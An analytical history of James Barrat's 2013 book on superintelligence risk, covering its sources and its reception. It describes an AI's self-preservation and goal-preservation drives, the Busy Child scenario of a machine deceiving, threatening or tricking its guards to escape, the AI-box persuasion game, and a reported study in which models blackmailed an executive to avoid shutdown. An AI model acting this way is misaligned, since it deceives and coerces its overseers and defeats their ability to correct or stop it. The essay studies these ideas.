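# James Barrat's influence as an early popularizer of superintelligence risk

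## Public knowledge of superintelligence risk before 2013

In *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat told readers with no technical training that machines smarter than people might drive humanity to extinction. The book came out the year before the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and before Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk made the same worry famous. This makes it a useful case for studying how the idea spread from a small group of specialists to the general public.

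### The basic terms

By 2013 computers could beat people at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but each program could do only one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Barrat likes to define intelligence as the ability to learn and to solve problems in a variety of novel environments, a definition he credits to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task.

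The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reason in 1965, and Barrat explains it plainly in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book. A machine that is better than people at everything they use their brains for is also better at making such machines. It could improve itself or build a smarter successor, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In the scenario that opens the book, each round of self-rewriting raises the machine's intelligence by 3 percent. Because the gains compound, about 234 rounds would raise it a thousandfold.

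That calculation assumes the gains never shrink, and they might. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues acknowledged that the easiest improvements probably come first and that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate. They still expected it to be high, partly because by the time someone writes the right software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at great speed.

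The last term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It covers asteroids and engineered plagues as well as machines.

### What a general reader could have met

Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom raised his point outside science fiction, and for decades most people's picture of a dangerous machine came from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with HAL 9000, and the *Terminator* series, with Skynet. Barrat thinks the films did harm. He said in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017) that audiences had watched humans beat the machines so many times that they thought the danger was under control. This is a guess, and it seems about as plausible that the films kept the worry alive.

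Warnings also appeared in nonfiction, including an essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge called this point the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working. He considered human extinction one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. He also thought that trying to confine such a machine was hopeless, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them helpful advice that also enabled it to escape.

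Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. *Whole Earth Review* printed a version that winter, and the text then spread widely online, so it probably reached technology enthusiasts much more than newspaper readers. Barrat's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, is very close to Vinge's wording from twenty years earlier.

In *March of the Machines* (1997), the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick argued that commercial pressure and military rivalry would carry machines past human intelligence. After that, he thought, a machine takeover was all but inevitable and humanity would become "merely an insignificant historical dot". The book received unfavorable reviews in *New Scientist*, where Don Braben complained that Warwick never clearly defined intelligence, and in the *New Statesman*, where John Durant objected to a passage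 that described the chess computer Deep Blue as deliberately letting Garry Kasparov win.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, received more attention when *Wired* made his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" its cover story in April 2000. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) could make humans an endangered species, and he raised the possibility of giving up some lines of research altogether. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article from that October, Dixon (2000) reported comparisons with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Joy was then still giving a talk or writing a follow-up article at least once a week.

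Intelligent machines were the least persuasive of Joy's three dangers, though. Even Dixon, who took the essay seriously, found the worry about robots "more far-out" than the rest because machine intelligence was then so feeble. In his first chapter, Barrat supposes that his readers have heard doomsday warnings about nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and wonders why AI is missing from them. That is not quite right, since Joy's warning included AI in the form of robots.

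The best-known writer on superintelligence was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was optimistic about it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he expected people to merge with the technology and, with luck, live indefinitely. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, called Kurzweil "by far the most prominent spokesperson" for AI's potential to transform the world in *Our Final Invention*, his *Scientific American* review of Barrat's book. Baum wrote that Kurzweil did acknowledge the risks, but in a tone that left readers thinking all was well. Readers who had come across superintelligence in a bookshop had therefore most likely read an optimistic account of it. In *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, Danaylov (2013), an interviewer who specialized in the subject, called Barrat's book the most thorough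 "anti-*The Singularity Is Near*" book he had read.

The nearest precursor to Barrat's book was Miller's *Singularity Rising* (2012), a general-audience book on the risks and rewards of an intelligence explosion, published nearly a year earlier. The endorsements on its publisher's page suggest that it circulated among people who already knew the topic. The endorsers include the executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to the problem; Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the Singularity Summit conferences; and Vinge. Another endorser, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, wrote that the world had "waited too long" for a thorough account of this kind aimed at the general public, and that Miller had now provided it. A blurb is weak evidence, but this one suggests that at least one person close to the subject thought Miller had filled the gap before Barrat's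 book came out.

Barrat was not the first to warn about superintelligence, and he has never claimed to be. Asked what was new in his thinking, he replied in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that Joy and the Singularity Institute had long given the central warning, and that he had added the risk of people misusing AI and having accidents with it on the way to human-level machines. He was, however, early in giving a whole book to the danger from AI and drawing on the people who had worked out the detailed arguments. Vinge had written for a symposium, Joy had spread his alarm over three technologies, and Kurzweil was optimistic. Warwick was alarmed enough, but he wrote before most of those arguments existed.

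### The research circle in 2013

There were few of these people. The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been working on the problem since 2000. In a short 2010 summary of the institute's case, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that a superintelligent machine might, out of indifference rather than malice, find other uses for the resources that people need to stay alive. They disagreed with Joy about the remedy, arguing that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because advanced AI would offer such large benefits and such a tempting competitive advantage. They proposed instead to work out how to build "Friendly AI", an advanced AI whose goals stay good for people even as it rewrites itself.

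The institute said it was too small to carry out the research it thought necessary. It hoped to get others started through visiting fellowships and the annual Singularity Summit, which ran from 2006 to 2012. It was also not trying to write for the public. The summary expresses an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and its six recommended readings are a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes and five other pieces, which are journal articles, conference papers and a chapter in the collection *Death and Anti-Death*. In 2010, anyone who wanted the full argument rather than a sketch of it had to find these publications.

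Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, was the other main institute studying the subject. Smithsonian magazine quoted Barrat as saying that the two institutes were "almost alone in addressing this problem". A third group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, was just forming. KCRW, a California public radio station, noted in recommending Barrat's book that Martin Rees, a senior British scientist, had launched the centre with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype.

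Little of this work had reached the press. Baum wrote that AGI was "essentially never in the news" and that most AI researchers did not worry about it. *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (John 2016) quotes a passage of the book in which Barrat reports that only a minority of the AGI developers he had spoken with had read anything by MIRI, the Oxford institute or Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Many did not know that a community of worried researchers existed.

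John, a critical reviewer, thinks Barrat contradicts himself here, because elsewhere in the book he describes a vigorous debate among computer scientists. Both statements can be true, since that debate was about the much narrower question of whether copying the architecture of the human brain would solve problems or create them. A better reason for caution is that Barrat was reporting an impression from his own interviews, in a book meant to fill the gap he described. Baum's independent remark about the news makes the impression easier to believe.

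Barrat gave several explanations for the silence about superintelligence risk. He said that some experts thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, and that people are slow to react to a disaster they have never seen. He also told Smithsonian magazine that many AI developers relied on contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and did not want to raise anything that looked political. He did not name any of them, so the claim is hard to check.

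### Barrat's route to the subject

Barrat came to superintelligence risk from television and had no research record in AI. For about twenty years he had written, directed and produced documentaries for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel, public television and others, mostly on archaeology, history and exploration. Danaylov lists among them *The Gospel of Judas*, which set ratings records for the National Geographic Channel in 2006, and *Extreme Cave Diving* (2009), made for the science series *NOVA*. Macmillan Speakers, his speakers' bureau, fairly describes his career in its promotional copy, *James Barrat*, as introducing audiences to complex ideas.

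Barrat came to the subject in 2000 while on assignment for the cable channel TLC, making a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. Kurzweil expected longer lives and enhanced brains, and Brooks insisted that robots would be allies. Clarke, the pessimist of the three, told Barrat that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, not because they are the fastest or strongest, and that once they share the planet with something more intelligent, it will steer the future instead. Barrat has repeated the remark in interviews ever since.

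Barrat's later recollections suggest that his views changed more slowly than in the usual account, in which Clarke converted him on the spot. Danaylov wrote that the interview "transformed entirely" Barrat's views, and on the second page of the book Barrat says that he had been "drunk with AI's potential" until doubt crept in and festered. In WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a public television interview, he said that he started the book in about 2009 as a celebration. He had been reading Kurzweil and thinking of the internet as a kind of giant brain with an intelligence of its own. Then he kept hitting what he called "pockets of turbulence".

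Clarke's remark was one of them. Another was a habit Barrat noticed in AI experts, which he named the five-minute problem. A speaker would talk for 45 minutes about what the technology could do, then mention in the last five that it might escape control and perhaps destroy everyone. Memories from sixteen years earlier are not very reliable, but the two accounts are reasonably consistent if his doubt dates from 2000 and his alarm from researching the book. He told an audience in 2013 that the two years of writing had been among the most enjoyable of his life and also the most harrowing, because he had found more bad news than he was ready for.

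Barrat, a filmmaker, told Mountain Beltway that a good discussion of AI contains too much information for a film. He said he wrote for "a wide general audience with no technical background" because public discussion of the dangers was missing. In the WXXI interview, he said that he "didn't originate most of these ideas" and credited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, who he said should be a household name.

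## What Our Final Invention told general readers in 2013

Barrat's first chapter plainly shows his debts to other people. It opens with a story about a supercomputer, named the Busy Child by its makers, that is rewriting its own code. They let it absorb the internet during development, then disconnected it from the outside world because they expected an intelligence explosion. It passes human level, and two days later it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. If each rewrite raises its intelligence by 3 percent, that means one rewrite about every twelve minutes.

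Barrat then uses ideas from three people to explain what happens next. The runaway growth comes from Good, and the machine's pursuit of energy, improvement and continued existence comes from Omohundro. The sealed room, the contest with the guards, and the idea that a machine could kill everyone without disliking anyone come from Yudkowsky.

Barrat conveys the machine's position by asking readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner could offer the mice a recipe for a superb cheese torte, or promise to protect them from whatever the cats are building. In the story's worst case, the AI escapes and gets people to build microscopic machines that copy themselves and convert the planet into useful material. The machines take some people apart, and their waste heat kills the rest.

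Barrat took less care with the numbers here. He says each tiny machine copies itself in a minute and a half, producing 68 billion machines after ten hours. But reaching 68 billion takes 36 doublings, which would take under an hour at that speed. Ten hours would be correct if copying took about 17 minutes, the time the engineer K. Eric Drexler used for the same example in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Barrat's argument does not depend on these figures, but the error suggests that he meant the scenario as an illustration rather than a worked-out forecast.

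### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's argument takes up one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about brains, memory and meaning. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, his term for a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

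Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It does follow from Good's definition that such a machine could design better machines, but the explosion needs further premises that the definition does not supply.

Good's argument assumes that somebody can build an ultraintelligent machine, which he thought would more likely than not happen before 2000. It also assumes that going from human-level intelligence to far beyond it is cheap. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since people can already make brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build that machine, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent, but he gave no calculation. Barrat repeats the claim as superintelligence "for a few dollars more".

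The biggest gap concerns the size of each improvement. If every redesign adds 3 percent, as in the Busy Child, intelligence grows without limit. If the first redesign adds 3 percent, the next 1.5 percent, the next 0.75 percent and so on, the machine keeps improving forever but never gets more than about 6 percent above its starting point. Both cases fit Good's definition, so the definition can't settle which is closer to the truth. That depends on whether each machine's extra skill outpaces the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

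Good considered another way the chain might break. He mentioned a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually. He described the paper as speculative and its conclusions as mainly his own opinions.

Barrat noticed that people who quote Good's famous paragraph usually drop the clause about docility, and that they also leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Together, the two passages suggest that Good thought the machine was necessary and that it might be uncontrollable. Barrat points out that, in Good's version, people would have to learn from the machine itself how to control it.

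Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns from experience. He thought its teachers would train it with reward and punishment, much as they would a child. Barrat adds his own objection that such networks are "black boxes", because engineers can see what goes in and what comes out but do not understand what happens in between. He concludes that the networks can never be verifiably safe. The point about opacity was worth making to general readers in 2013, but the conclusion is too strong, because people establish that many things, such as medicines, are safe enough without fully understanding how they work.

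### The note from 1998

Barrat's main addition to the historical record came from a trip to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught statistics at Virginia Tech. Good had recently died, so Barrat interviewed his friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion for thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, though she could not at first remember the occasion.

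On Barrat's last day in town, Pendleton gave him a copy of a biography that Good had written of himself, playfully, in the third person. The computer society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, had asked Good for it in 1998, when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He submitted it, but no one read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. Barrat read it in his car outside a data center.

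In the note, Good quoted his opening sentence from 1965 and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in it should be "extinction". He thought that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

Good's note is a real find, but Barrat claims more than it supports. Good expressed only a suspicion, but in the first chapter Barrat says that Good changed his mind and concluded that superintelligence is "our greatest threat". Barrat also says that he had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil, which makes the note look like a complete reversal.

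Good had never been entirely optimistic. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM about perceptrons, an early type of neural network, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). On the last page of the text, he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

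The lecture also contains an early version of the later debate about how quickly the transition to machine intelligence would happen. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if developed within the century, would take about 13 to 30 years. He suspected that such a brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He favored work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would slow this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

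Good was more hopeful in the 1965 paper, but still divided. He joked that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated value to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make humanity redundant.

Good therefore considered extermination possible for about forty years. By 1998 he seems to have thought it more likely and harder to prevent. In the lecture, a good outcome depended on the aims that people gave the machines, but by the time of the note he thought rivalry between countries had taken that choice away from them. That is still a substantial change of heart, and Barrat was right to publish it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences".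 This is roughly fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to the lecture, an IBM research report that probably had few readers.

The lecture also contradicts Barrat's chronology. He dates IBM's request that Good evaluate the perceptron to 1960 and the origin of the intelligence explosion idea to talks in 1962, but both appear in the 1958 lecture. He suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and President Kennedy's assassination may have been on Good's mind as he formed the idea, but both happened years later, and Good had finished the first draft of the 1965 paper seven months before Kennedy died.

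The idea of AI risk probably has no single origin. Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of early thinking on the subject, beginning with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and concluded that the ideas changed gradually as people passed them on over many decades. In 1952, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could assemble copies of itself and, because it could learn, make other machines better adapted than it was.

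Others have since repeated the note, citing Barrat as their source. Wikipedia quotes it in its articles on Good and on existential risk from AI, with a citation to Barrat's book in both. A course page at Roanoke College quotes the change from "survival" to "extinction" and credits the words to Barrat. It also credits him with Vinge's remark about disturbing consequences, and it quotes Good's line about the last invention without the clause on docility, an omission Barrat had complained about.

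### Omohundro's chess robot

Good gave a reason to expect very capable machines but said little about what they would do. Omohundro (2008) tried to answer that question in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that a system with goals will tend to model its own workings and improve them. As it improves itself, it will tend to make its goals precise by expressing them as a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. It will then tend to choose the action with the highest expected score.

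Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. He presented it at a 2008 conference on AGI, just after the roboticist Ron Arkin had spoken about the ethics of military robots and joked that some listeners might wish the subject were chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm unless its designers were very careful, and that it would resist being turned off. The text of his talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is credited to his company, Self-Aware Systems.

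*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins. Any action that removes the risk and sacrifices fewer than 100 wins raises the expected total, so a robot that maximizes expected wins will take it, even though nobody has programmed it to fear death.

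The other drives follow from the same reasoning. More computing power would let the robot play better, so it has a reason to acquire computers, or money to buy them. Copies of itself could play more games. If someone changed its goal so that it preferred checkers, it would win fewer chess games, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. An abstract on the Self-Aware Systems website lists six drives: self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement.

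Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the point about switching off to one sentence that he said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. He had expected adults to agree and start designing safer systems. Instead, some audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

The logic is simple, but it rests on three conditions. The robot has to know that the switch exists, foresee how the switch would change its score, and have some way of affecting the switch. The chess programs of 2013 met none of these conditions, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus soon raised a similar objection to the book. Omohundro's claim was about sufficiently advanced systems. He called the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he proposed ways of counteracting them.

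The Busy Child has most of these drives. It seeks energy or cash, improves itself, makes copies of itself, and avoids anything that would stop it from reaching its goals. In his chapter on Omohundro, Barrat groups the drives under four headings: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He simplifies the drives but keeps the link between goals and behavior, explaining that the machine will not want anyone to turn it off because it could then not fulfill its goals.

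The hedge largely disappears from the opening chapter, where Barrat writes that AI "will have its own drives". He says the drives appear once a machine is self-aware, by which he means that it knows its own skills and weaknesses. This is close to Omohundro's point about self-modeling, but many readers will have taken him to mean consciousness. The jacket copy, which Barrat's publisher still uses, goes further with the phrase "survival drives much like our own". But Barrat warns in the chapter against assuming that a machine will have human motives.

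Barrat does not always follow that warning. He writes that the Busy Child "wants its freedom" and tells readers to imagine themselves in its position. A few pages after telling readers what drives a superintelligence will have, he also writes that any behavior people can imagine for it is potentially as likely as any other. Barrat could have explained more clearly how Omohundro's argument can resolve this contradiction. Omohundro predicts what a machine will need to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, but does not predict the goal itself.

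### Yudkowsky's box and Friendly AI

Vinge had argued that confining a machine that might resist its makers would fail, and Yudkowsky tested the idea with a game called the AI-box experiment. He played a confined AI, a volunteer played its keeper, and they exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The keeper only had to keep refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky says he talked his way out in three of five sessions, but he has never released the transcripts.

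This is weak evidence, because there were five games, the keepers were volunteers, and outsiders cannot check what persuaded them. Still, it counts against being confident that a person who has decided to refuse will always keep refusing, and a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's game tested only persuasion, but in the Busy Child, Barrat gives the machine other ways to escape. The guards have a single rule, never to connect the machine to a network, and they "have to lose just once". The machine runs many copies of itself to rehearse its escape. It might threaten the guards, befriend them, play dead so that they connect it to other equipment for tests, or hide its own code inside a gift of software. Barrat's version is more frightening and also harder to assess, because he can always give the machine another trick.

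Yudkowsky's preferred answer was Friendly AI, and Barrat explains why the friendliness would have to be built in from the start. By the time the Busy Child's makers think of adding it, the machine is a thousand times more intelligent than they are and has no reason to let them change its goals. Barrat uses Omohundro's point about goal preservation to support Yudkowsky's point about timing.

Barrat also shows why friendliness is hard to specify. He writes that an AI told to keep someone safe might imprison that person at home, and one told to make people happy might put them on life support and stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, do not solve the problem. Barrat observes that a robot could obey an order to put dimethylmercury in someone's shampoo if it did not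 know that the chemical is a poison. These examples are easy to remember and convey most of Yudkowsky's point that people care about many things at once and a short instruction leaves out nearly all of them.

Barrat stayed closest to his source on the idea that an AI could harm people out of indifference. In his chapter for the Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes (2008), Yudkowsky had written that an AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are made of atoms it can use for something else. Barrat changes the atoms to molecules and adds everyday comparisons. A hurricane is not trying to kill anyone, and farmers do not hate field mice, yet they plow up the animals' nests without asking. Yudkowsky did not publish a book for general readers on the subject until 2025, so many people probably first met this argument in Barrat's words.

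Barrat is much vaguer about the remedy than about the danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted researchers to work out how to build a Friendly AI. Barrat presents this as an enormous task that may be impossible, and in the opening chapter he asks readers to join "the most important conversation humanity can have".

### The detective story and the research behind it

Most of the book is reporting, and Barrat appears as an investigator who travels, interviews people and follows up what they tell him. The clearest example is the chapter on Good, which has a dead man with a wartime secret, a witness who half remembers something, and a document that turns up on the last day. The publisher's page for Barrat quotes Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, calling the book "a thrilling detective story". This form let Barrat introduce abstract arguments one person at a time, and it gave readers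 a reason to continue. It also gave him a motive to tidy the history, because a late conversion makes a better ending than a gradual loss of hope. This may be why he left out the IBM lecture.

He was more careful with the arguments than with the dates. When the book came out, Muehlhauser broke its case down into six claims and gave, for each, the chapters that make it and the scholarly papers that support it. The claims are roughly these:

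1. An intelligence explosion will probably happen this century.
2. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to take control of the future from people.
3. High intelligence does not bring benevolence with it.
4. Almost any final goal gives a machine the same few intermediate goals.
5. Human values are complex and hard to specify.
6. Human values are also fragile, so a machine that had nearly all of them right could still produce a terrible world.

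Barrat's book was, in effect, an accurate popular account of one small school of thought. It took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, the intermediate goals from Omohundro, and most of its thinking about values from Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser could match every claim to published papers, which is good evidence that Barrat understood the research and reported it faithfully. It is weaker evidence that the claims are true, because many of the papers came from MIRI, which Muehlhauser ran, or from its close associates.

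## How reviewers, columnists and Elon Musk spread the book, 2013 to 2015

Some of the book's first promoters came from the small group it described. Barrat's publisher quotes praise from Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and from Michael Vassar, one of its former presidents, who compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. It also quotes Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, two founders of the Cambridge centre. All four knew the subject well, but they wanted the public to take it seriously. Their praise is good evidence that specialists trusted Barrat to explain their ideas, but not that he could persuade anyone else.

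### The first reviews

Muehlhauser also reviewed the book in October 2013. He praised Barrat's research but complained that the book left readers without hope. His praise is weak evidence because he ran an institute that Barrat had treated favorably. His complaint is somewhat stronger evidence, although it also suited the institute, which wanted people to believe research could help.

Baum's review appeared on *Scientific American*'s guest blog, which published contributors' views, not the magazine's. Baum disclosed at the start that he knew Barrat, who had sent him a free advance copy in the hope of a review. He also disclosed that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI.

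Despite these ties, Baum did not accept Barrat's forecast. He wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and that his own 2009 study had found even AGI researchers divided about what would happen and when. He still argued that AI deserved far more attention than it was getting, because NASA and others take asteroid impacts seriously and he thought a major AI event much more probable than a major impact. This argument works for readers who doubt that disaster is likely, but it depends on Baum's estimate of the relative probabilities, and he gave no figures for it.

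Baum's main criticism was that Barrat spent only about half a chapter on what people could do about the risk. Baum suggested two approaches, designing safe AI and stopping people from building dangerous AI, and thought a ban on high-frequency trading might be a reasonable place to start.

Barrat said more about solutions in interviews. He told Smithsonian magazine that AI developers should hold a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where genetic researchers who had suspended their work agreed on safety rules in the 1970s. He also wanted a partnership between companies and governments, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where developers could share ideas about security. But both proposals were ways to get people talking, and he listed solutions among the questions he had left unanswered.

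Baum's review reached readers beyond the blog when Yahoo News reprinted it, as his own organization, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, noted in *New Review Of AI Risk Book Our Final Invention*.

### Marcus in *The New Yorker*

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, brought the book to a much larger audience that October with a *New Yorker* essay that the Oxford Martin School later reposted. Marcus had no declared tie to Barrat or MIRI and was known for his skepticism about AI claims. Kurzweil had forecast human-level AI in less than two decades, and Marcus thought it would take at least twice as long. He still expected machines to surpass people at almost everything before the end of the century, and he wrote that Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried".

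Marcus wrote that Barrat had borrowed his core argument from Omohundro, and quoted Omohundro's remark that a sufficiently smart chess robot might also want to build a spaceship. He called this a "glib presumption" on Barrat's part, arguing that machines good enough to play chess, such as IBM's Deep Blue, had not shown "the slightest interest in acquiring resources".

That is true of Deep Blue, but it is weak evidence against Omohundro's argument because Deep Blue, like other chess programs, met none of the argument's conditions. A fair test needs a system that can act in the world and understand its owners' plans.

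The AI company Anthropic has since run such tests. It reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) that models from several developers, working as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and the result is more about self-protection than acquiring resources. Still, Marcus's observation no longer holds for AI in general.

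Marcus also partly answered his own objection. He wrote that machines' goals could change as they became smarter, and that once computers could reprogram and improve themselves, nobody could simply dismiss the risk that they would outwit people in a contest for resources. This differs from Omohundro's argument, in which the danger comes from a goal that stays the same. Marcus named the right source for the argument, but gave readers of *The New Yorker* a rather different explanation of why it might be true.

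The technology blog 33rd Square said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2013) that Marcus was raising the alarm, which slightly overstated what he had written. Marcus remained moderate in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (2014), an article for *The Wall Street Journal*. He granted that Hawking and Musk had a point, but thought the threat to human existence was many decades away. He was more concerned about the control people were already giving to automated systems.

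### From the web to *The Washington Post*

Readers who knew the book's argument only from a summary were much less impressed. On December 7, 2013, users of the discussion site MetaFilter began arguing about an article by Greg Scoblete of RealClearTechnology about the book. In one of the most popular replies, a user asked how many years AI had been "only thirty years away". Another commenter doubted that a machine could go from human level to superintelligence in hours, because large gains in computing would need new hardware that people would have to build. Others thought climate change and antibiotic resistance were more urgent.

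One commenter looked in the article for an explanation of why intelligence would lead to killing and found only one sentence, about competition for energy. The commenter asked why a more intelligent being could not see that killing was wrong. Barrat answers this in his book, where he argues at length that intelligence does not bring benevolence. That argument was evidently easy to leave out of a short article, and the conclusion looked silly without it.

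The reviewer at Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) read the whole book and came away less sure of his doubts. He had begun programming mainframe computers in the 1960s and remembered the failed promises of artificial intelligence, such as the 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. He found a few "goofs" in the book, such as a reference to Newton's second law of thermodynamics, but thought none of them damaged the argument. He ended up ambivalent, and could not easily see why an intelligence explosion would not follow if machines ever reached human level.

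Two days later, on December 18, Matt Miller (not the Miller who wrote *Singularity Rising*) recommended the book to a political audience. In *Artificial intelligence* (2013), his column for *The Washington Post*, he told readers that if they read just one book about frightening technology, it should be Barrat's. He had read parts of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* a few years earlier and found it unsettling, so he already knew some of the work that Barrat argued against.

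Miller passed on Barrat's reporting more than his theory. He wrote that the researchers Barrat had met all knew about the risk of runaway AI but spent no time on it, and that most, when pressed, admitted it was wishful thinking to assume AI would be friendly. Barrat also told him that an alarming number of highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses to escape to. Barrat named none of them, so this claim is no easier to check than his claim about researchers and Pentagon contracts.

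Miller ended by asking President Obama to use the next month's State of the Union address to announce a commission on the promise and dangers of AI. Obama did not. Still, within three months of the book's publication, a columnist in a leading American newspaper had turned Barrat's warning into a specific request to the president, which Barrat had not done in the book.

KCRW released Miller's 41-minute podcast interview with Barrat on the same day. Its introduction repeats much of the column, so the station's recommendation and the newspaper's are one person's opinion.

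### How reviewers changed the message

Ronald Bailey's review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, led another reviewer to the book. Bailey called it "terrific" and explained Omohundro's drives, Yudkowsky's remark about atoms, and several proposals for controlling AI. One was to have each generation of AI help build the next, with a proof of safety at every step. A blogger at Quicksilber read Bailey's review, then the book, and published his own review on January 13, 2014. Barrat also appeared on the television program *The Independents* with Robin Hanson, a more optimistic economist. The R Street Institute's preview of the program, *Tonight on the Independents*, referred viewers to Bailey's review.

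The Quicksilber blogger found Barrat more convincing on the danger of superintelligence than on how soon it would arrive. Barrat had argued that because supercomputers can model weather and nuclear explosions, the human brain is probably within reach too. The blogger replied that modeling a thing is not the same as reproducing it, and that a detailed model of a brain would not necessarily think.

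His other objection was that nobody knew how to program consciousness, which plotting against humanity seemed to require. James C. Banks, a writer with no stated tie to Barrat or MIRI, made a similar point in *Man vs. Machine*, published in the *Washington Examiner*. Banks argued that a machine would avoid a hot oven only as far as a person had told it to, and that without full self-consciousness it would always depend on people for its drive.

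Both writers took Barrat's "self-aware" to mean conscious, but Omohundro's argument does not require consciousness. The argument is also compatible with Banks's point about borrowed drive, since people give the chess robot its goal. Banks nonetheless thought Barrat had credibly separated himself from science fiction and raised questions that deserved more attention. He also preferred Barrat's predictions to Kurzweil's.

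Shorter reviews left out more of the argument. The *Science News* reviewer attributed the drives to an unnamed AI researcher and wrote that a self-aware machine "would not be interested in remaining under human control". This makes the machine sound like a rebel rather than a system pursuing the goal it was built with.

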